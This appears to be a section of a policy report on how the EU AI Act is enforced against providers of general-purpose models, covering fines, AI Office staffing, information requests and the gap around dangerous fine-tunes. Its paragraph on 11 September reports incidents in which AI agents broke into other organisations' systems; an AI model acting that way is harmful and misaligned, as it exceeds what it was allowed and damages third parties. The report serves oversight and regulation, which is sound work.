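In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the provider has infringed the Act. The second condition is hard to meet when the danger comes from someone else's fine-tune and the original provider had no duty to prevent it.

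Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, gives false information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. It cannot fine a provider for failing to assess systemic risk if the provider has no duty to do so, but it could fine that provider for ignoring a valid request. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

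### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Before that date, the European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it preferred technical discussions with providers and planned to use its formal powers where discussions were not enough.

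The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published before August, reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 28 July 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The trade publication Forkast reported that the office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, with a deadline of 8 September, and Mätzler reported on 2 December that it had appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. Even with these additions, the office could not examine every model on Hugging Face and would have to rely on providers, researchers and complaints to find a dangerous fine-tune.

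The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, mostly about safety and copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. Soares reported on 21 September that the requests covered how providers protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor them after release. Monitoring is the most relevant to fine-tuning, because it is how an original provider would learn what others had done with its model.

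On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could use its strongest powers to restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The incidents have since led to more specific questions. According to a Euronews report of 14 October, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. On 24 November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

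These cases show how much the system depends on providers' own reports. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups make a similar point about the Act's most demanding duties. The groups call on the EU to develop the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute and test results.

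Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing, before a model is on the market (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 17 October 2026). A similar question would arise if a company fine-tuned a model on pathogens and used it only in its own laboratory. The Guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Purely internal research might therefore fall outside the rules.

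None of the enforcement action reported up to early December 2026 appears to concern a CBRN fine-tune. The Commission does not appear to have announced designating any model, and there is no public record of a qualified alert. The scientific panel had a chair and vice-chair by mid-November, and Article 90 does not require it to publish its alerts, so it may have issued one without public notice.
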